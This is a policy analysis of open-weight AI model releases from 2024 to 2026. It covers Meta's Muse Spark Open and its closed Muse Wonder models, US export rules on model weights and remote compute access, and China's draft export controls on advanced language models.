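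Meta promised at the same time to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported that the model has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3.1, but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Some of its layers are divided into 256 "experts", or groups of parameters, and the model selects eight for each token. This saves computation, but the machine running the model still has to hold all 816 billion parameters.

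Meta says that two Apple Mac Studio computers can run the model, which a small company or a wealthy enthusiast could afford. Each computer can have 512 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about a terabyte. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 1,632 gigabytes, so the version for these machines has to store each parameter in roughly one byte or less. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) lists several hosting companies that also offer the model, including Groq and Together AI.

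#### How safe the published version is

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people can modify it and run it outside the company's control. Meta says the model met release criteria based on a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

This is hard to reconcile with the July report. In that report, Meta could not rule out that version 1.1 would be high risk in two areas without safeguards. Three months later, it published a version of 1.2 whose safeguards users can remove. The extra training is unlikely to have solved the problem, since users can undo it by fine-tuning the model. Meta's tests may have shown that even a retrained version fell below the high-risk level. The company may also have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, or changed the threshold in its new framework.

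Alternatively, Meta may have considered the added danger small because Kimi K3 and other strong models were already public. That would be a reasonable application of marginal risk, but it would mean Meta had moved away from the fixed baseline it adopted in April. Outsiders can now settle part of the question by fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and testing what it can do, which they could not do with the closed version.

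#### Early results

Most of the early evidence about Muse Spark Open's abilities comes from Meta, whose own comparison shows that Chinese models remain strong. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming test, compared with 85 for the Chinese model Kimi K3, but did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools.

If these figures are right, Meta has given developers a credible American alternative but has not clearly retaken the lead. That may be enough for companies that want to avoid Chinese models for legal or political reasons, but may not win over developers who choose whichever open model is best for programming.

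#### The models Meta kept

Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Zuckerberg described them as a much larger and more advanced class of models than Muse Spark. According to The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model, and can it help Meta stay*, developers can access them through the Meta Model API and Muse Code, a programming tool. Meta also planned to use them in the paid version of its personal agent.

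Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for Griffin's *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). Griffin cautioned that companies can game benchmarks and that the claim still needed outside testing. According to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026), Meta said Wonder had the company's strongest safeguards yet against misuse for weapons and hacking but still let defenders use its hacking skills. Meta can offer a dangerous ability to some users and refuse it to others only while it controls access to the model.

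Zuckerberg also wrote in September that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, ETV Bharat reported. A month earlier, he had warned that a policy delaying American releases by even one month could threaten the country's lead. The two positions are consistent if he prefers a company's own judgement to a government rule. But if Meta could wait several months, a one-month delay is probably less dangerous in general than he suggested.

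### Whether a second-best open model is enough

Meta now publishes strong models and sells stronger ones. Its supporters can fairly say that Zuckerberg never promised to publish everything, as Chavez noticed in 2024. Muse Spark Open gives startups, universities and hospitals a capable model that they can run privately and that no company can take away. Other companies can also host it in competition with Meta's paid service, so the release probably cost Meta some revenue.

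This meets much of the 2024 argument for the people Zuckerberg said a closed world would shut out, because most of them need a good model they control more than they need the best one.

The arrangement does less for outside scrutiny. Researchers can examine Muse Spark Open, but its faults may differ from those of Wonder, which is larger and was built later. If open models are safer because anybody can inspect them, the most capable model needs inspection most, and Meta has kept that one closed. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the greatest danger was leading developers training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Meta avoids that by selling access to Wonder, but OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models too.

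The arrangement also departs from Zuckerberg's 2024 argument about attackers and defenders, which relied on both having similar generations of models. Meta's approved customers can have a better model than someone who runs Muse Spark Open without safeguards. This may well be safer than publishing both models, but the added safety would come from restricting the best one, as critics of open release had recommended all along.

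Keeping Wonder closed is hardest to reconcile with Zuckerberg's claim that closing American models was pointless because China would steal them. If that were true, withholding Meta's best model would have given the United States no advantage. Meta might still have gained revenue, so the decision does not prove that Zuckerberg stopped believing the claim, but it does show that Meta no longer considered the claim a sufficient reason to publish.

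Meta published Muse Spark Open 190 days after it launched the first Muse Spark, roughly as long as Chinese open-weight models took to match closed American ones in 2026. Waiting that long gives defenders some time and lets Meta make some sales, and by then publishing the weights adds much less to what attackers can already download. After the same delay, Meta would publish Wonder's weights in April 2027. If it still withholds them after open Chinese models have caught up, marginal risk will no longer be a good explanation, and Meta's commercial reasons will look more important.

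## What the American and Chinese governments did

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted governments would conclude that supporting open source was in their interest. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both endorsed open-weight models in official statements. Both had also moved to limit foreign access to some of their countries' most capable models.

### The American decision to leave published weights alone

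A week after the letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden had requested in an executive order. NTIA considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring it, or accepting and promoting it. It advised the government not to restrict publication "at this time" but to collect evidence and prepare to respond quickly to specific risks.

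NTIA based this on marginal risk. It assessed the risks specific to open weights and set aside the general risks of AI, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It also admitted that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

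When evidence is thin, this standard favours publication, because nobody can show that the added risk is large enough to justify a restriction. Thin evidence could also be a reason to restrict, since a mistaken restriction can be lifted but published weights cannot be recalled. NTIA dealt with this partly by limiting its recommendation to "currently available systems" in its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024), and it said in the report that it had little insight into future models. But monitoring can only help a government decide about later releases.

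NTIA also took the risk from rival states seriously. It noted that leading laboratories had already copied Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models of similar ability, and warned that such work could undercut American export controls on chips. The agency accepted part of the argument against Zuckerberg's position but did not think that argument justified a restriction yet.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published the first rule on weights on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it became known, set up a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Open-weight models were exempt.

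This meant that an American company would need permission to send a closed model abroad but could publish the same model to the whole world without asking. In practice the exemption gave little away at the time. The rule's threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Llama 3.1 model needed about

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

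or roughly a third of the threshold. Even without the exemption, Meta could have published it.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before it had any effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) dates the withdrawal to May 2025. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in November 2026, when BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced".

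In July 2025, the White House moved further toward Zuckerberg's position. It said in its AI Action Plan that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, which gave them "geostrategic value". Rogin and Frankel quote this passage in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* as a forecast of the later surge in open models. The plan reflects the same view as Zuckerberg's, that a country gains influence when others build on its models, but it is a policy statement and is not binding.

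### American policy in 2026

In June 2026, the US government issued its first export control on an AI model, an order that led Anthropic to disable two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government reversed the order within weeks. Several foreign developers used the episode to advertise models that the US government could not disable. Besides Z.ai, Lawfare lists Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana, which promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They must have built these models before the order, so it could have affected only how and when they announced them.

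In early August, the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). This account does not come from a published policy. If it is accurate, the decision spares American developers a possible delay but fits badly with NTIA's advice to gather evidence. Testing before release is most valuable for a model that its developer cannot withdraw afterwards.

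The American government has continued to examine Chinese models. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. An American open-weight model could therefore reach the public with less government testing than the Chinese model Kimi K3 received.

#### The letter from 77 companies

On 27 July, shortly before this reported decision, technology companies published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to PPC Land (2026), 77 firms signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories argued that American leadership depends on a strong, open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on one frontier model (text hosted by Microsoft, 2026). CNAS noticed that they did not mention China, although competition with China had been one of Zuckerberg's main arguments for openness.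 They may have wanted to avoid drawing attention to how many of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping their best models closed. The letter is good evidence that large companies opposed restrictions on open weights, but not that they intended to publish their strongest models.

The letter also led to accusations that Anthropic was seeking a ban on open-weight models, a characterisation PPC Land describes as disputed. Anthropic had supported export controls on chips and accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation. Both positions would hurt the developers of many open-weight models, but neither amounts to asking the government to ban publishing weights.

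#### Chinese models and the House proposals

American authorities have been more willing to restrict Chinese models in their own offices than in the wider economy. In January 2025, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Texas barred it from state devices. Rogin and Frankel reported in August 2026 that the federal government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told them that the United States had to compete on open source rather than retreat from it.

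The two House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models made a similar recommendation in November, under Republican chairmen. Besides tighter chip controls and action against distillation, they proposed a national open-weight initiative, which Uren called their one great idea. It would give American developers:

- computing power paid for by the public
- shared facilities for testing models
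- a legal way to train on the outputs of American frontier models
- a dependable customer, through federal purchasing

Uren expected OpenAI and Anthropic to fight the third item because it would allow domestic competitors to do what Chinese developers are accused of doing without permission. The whole programme would fulfil Zuckerberg's prediction more fully than anything Washington had done before, since the government had mostly supported open models by leaving them alone. However, these are recommendations from two committees and do not have the force of law.

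### Controlling computing power instead

CNAS had recommended in August that the US government act against Chinese developers, and argued against banning their models or ignoring the risks. It said the developers got around chip controls partly by using foreign data centres. American rules restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but had left it unclear whether a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia.

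BIS addressed this with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the rule in response. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit covers a single data centre or several linked ones. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission if it later begins to provide such access.

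A chip's total in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it counts as about 16,000 units, and 12 million units equal about 750 H100s.

That is far too few to train a flagship model in a reasonable time. On the 16-bit numbers common in training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. In a day, 750 of them would perform

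750 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10²²

operations. The Chinese models with the most training compute took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. At this rate, training one would take more than two years.

Several provisions make the rule harder to avoid. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies. If a data centre's operator will not identify its customers, the supplier must assume that they include restricted companies. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

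The rule could still fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to regulate it.

#### The reported delays

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two Chinese developers had fallen behind or expected to. Its account, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on anonymous sources:

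- Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source blamed this partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said that the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.
- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expected this to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, which could push Kimi K4 back to about the middle of 2027.

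The new rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay to GLM-5.5 so far, because it took effect in the month when Z.ai had planned to publish the finished model. Moonshot's delay is a forecast that depends on circumstances that may not arise. VOA reported that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, gave some operators that already served Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and said it would decide case by case. However, the rule may already be having an effect. The Information reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and one of Reuters' sources said that the company was looking for computing power in Europe.

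The rule should affect developers differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba slow down in 2027 while DeepSeek keeps its pace, the rule will be a likely cause. If all of them slow down together, distillation safeguards or something else that affects them all would be a better explanation. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the gap with American models to widen at first, but thought the move to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to such controls.

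Z.ai may also have found a way to manage with smaller models. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

#### What computing controls can and cannot replace

Computing power is easier to control than published weights. A chip serves a limited number of customers at a time. Regulators can identify the owner of the building that houses it, and the owner can end a customer's contract. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after weights are public if they target the right chokepoints.

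These controls do not restrict models that already exist, and modifying a model takes much less computing power than training it. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company can still rent without triggering the licence rule could do this in less than three hours at the efficiency assumed above, or in about a day at a tenth of that efficiency. A strong published model therefore gives a developer most of what the computing rule is meant to withhold, as NTIA had warned.

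Muse Spark Open was not clearly better than Kimi K3, so its release probably did little to weaken the controls. A similar release would help Chinese developers more if they fall further behind. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had already begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

American policy is now close to the position Zuckerberg took in his August 2026 essay. The government restricts foreign access to computing power but has not restricted published weights.

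### China's support for open release

Chinese leaders have given open models more prominent support. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The same week, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes the organisation as a way to spread Chinese models abroad.

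Open release helps China cope with its shortage of computing power, which leaves it about two years behind the United States, according to leading Chinese founders cited by the Jamestown Foundation. Open weights also reach foreign users without an export licence. Homeland Security News Wire reports that developers in countries that are American allies and partners have built on Chinese models. Rakuten AI 3.0, announced as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen.

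Beijing's support for open-weight AI was always conditional. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi also called in his speech for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared these controls to the American ones on Anthropic, which Washington had lifted by then. In August, Jamestown's analysts expected a tiered system in which basic models could be released freely, frontier models would need security reviews, and the most sensitive models would be limited to domestic use.

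### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. It would also require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of the most advanced language models.

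ChinaTalk's close reading of the draft lists three tests, any one of which would be enough to make a model subject to licensing:

| Test | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None that had been released |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety | Depends on the ranking |

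The first threshold is the one the Biden administration used. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reported that China's Commerce Ministry condemned American controls on chips and "model parameters" in January 2025 as a misuse of export controls. Twenty-one months later, the ministry proposed similar controls of its own and cited international practice.

By itself, this threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also miss the models that worry security officials most. No released Chinese model had reached it, including Kimi K3, which completed a simulated attack on a company network. The size test does cover Kimi K3, but a developer could stay below it by designing a smaller model. The top-ten test is the hardest to avoid. It is also the hardest to predict, because rankings differ and the draft doesn't name an official one. Because the test takes usage into account,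 a cheap open model could become subject to controls just by becoming popular abroad.

The draft leaves considerable room for open release. It would not cover technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw Kimi K3's weights. Exports of open-source AI could also qualify for simplified procedures, including automatic licences. According to ChinaTalk, developers had an incentive to publish large models before the rule became final.

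One part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including those already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier case of such a requirement accompanying a draft. It was not certain that publishing weights counted as an export for this purpose, but the registration form requests details of exports made without a contract, a question that may be aimed at open release.

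Analysts disagreed about how much would change. In August, before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people had been predicting a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet Chinese companies had kept publishing models. After the draft appeared, Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was not stopping the releases but was making clear that it could. Automatic licensing fits her reading, because it would let most releases go ahead while giving the ministry a record of them and a way to refuse one.

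### What Chinese developers changed

A month after the draft, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm in cybersecurity and biology.

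The timing suggests that the draft influenced these decisions, but companies also had commercial reasons. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites ChinaTalk's observation in April, six months before the draft, that some Chinese laboratories had begun to withhold the weights of their latest models. ChinaTalk concluded that they could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away. Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, which would cost even more. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights, like Meta's launch of the closed Muse Spark, could have come from concern about safety, revenue or regulation.

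Reducing hacking functions may make published models safer, although Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, cautioned that no method can eliminate the risk. The reduction may also hurt some defenders, because companies in the position Hugging Face was in when it turned to GLM-5.2 will have fewer alternatives, unless the improved defensive skills that Ding and Anderson describe make up for the loss.

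In October, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft could mark a shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. He connected it to other countries' AI sovereignty, their ability to control the AI they depend on. Beijing could decide, for instance, whether Japanese and Singaporean developers get the next versions of DeepSeek and Qwen.

If Beijing restricts the release of China's strongest models abroad, American companies could withhold the weights of their own models with less fear of losing developers to Chinese rivals. But a company that kept publishing weights would also have more to gain, because developers outside China who want to run models themselves would have fewer sources.
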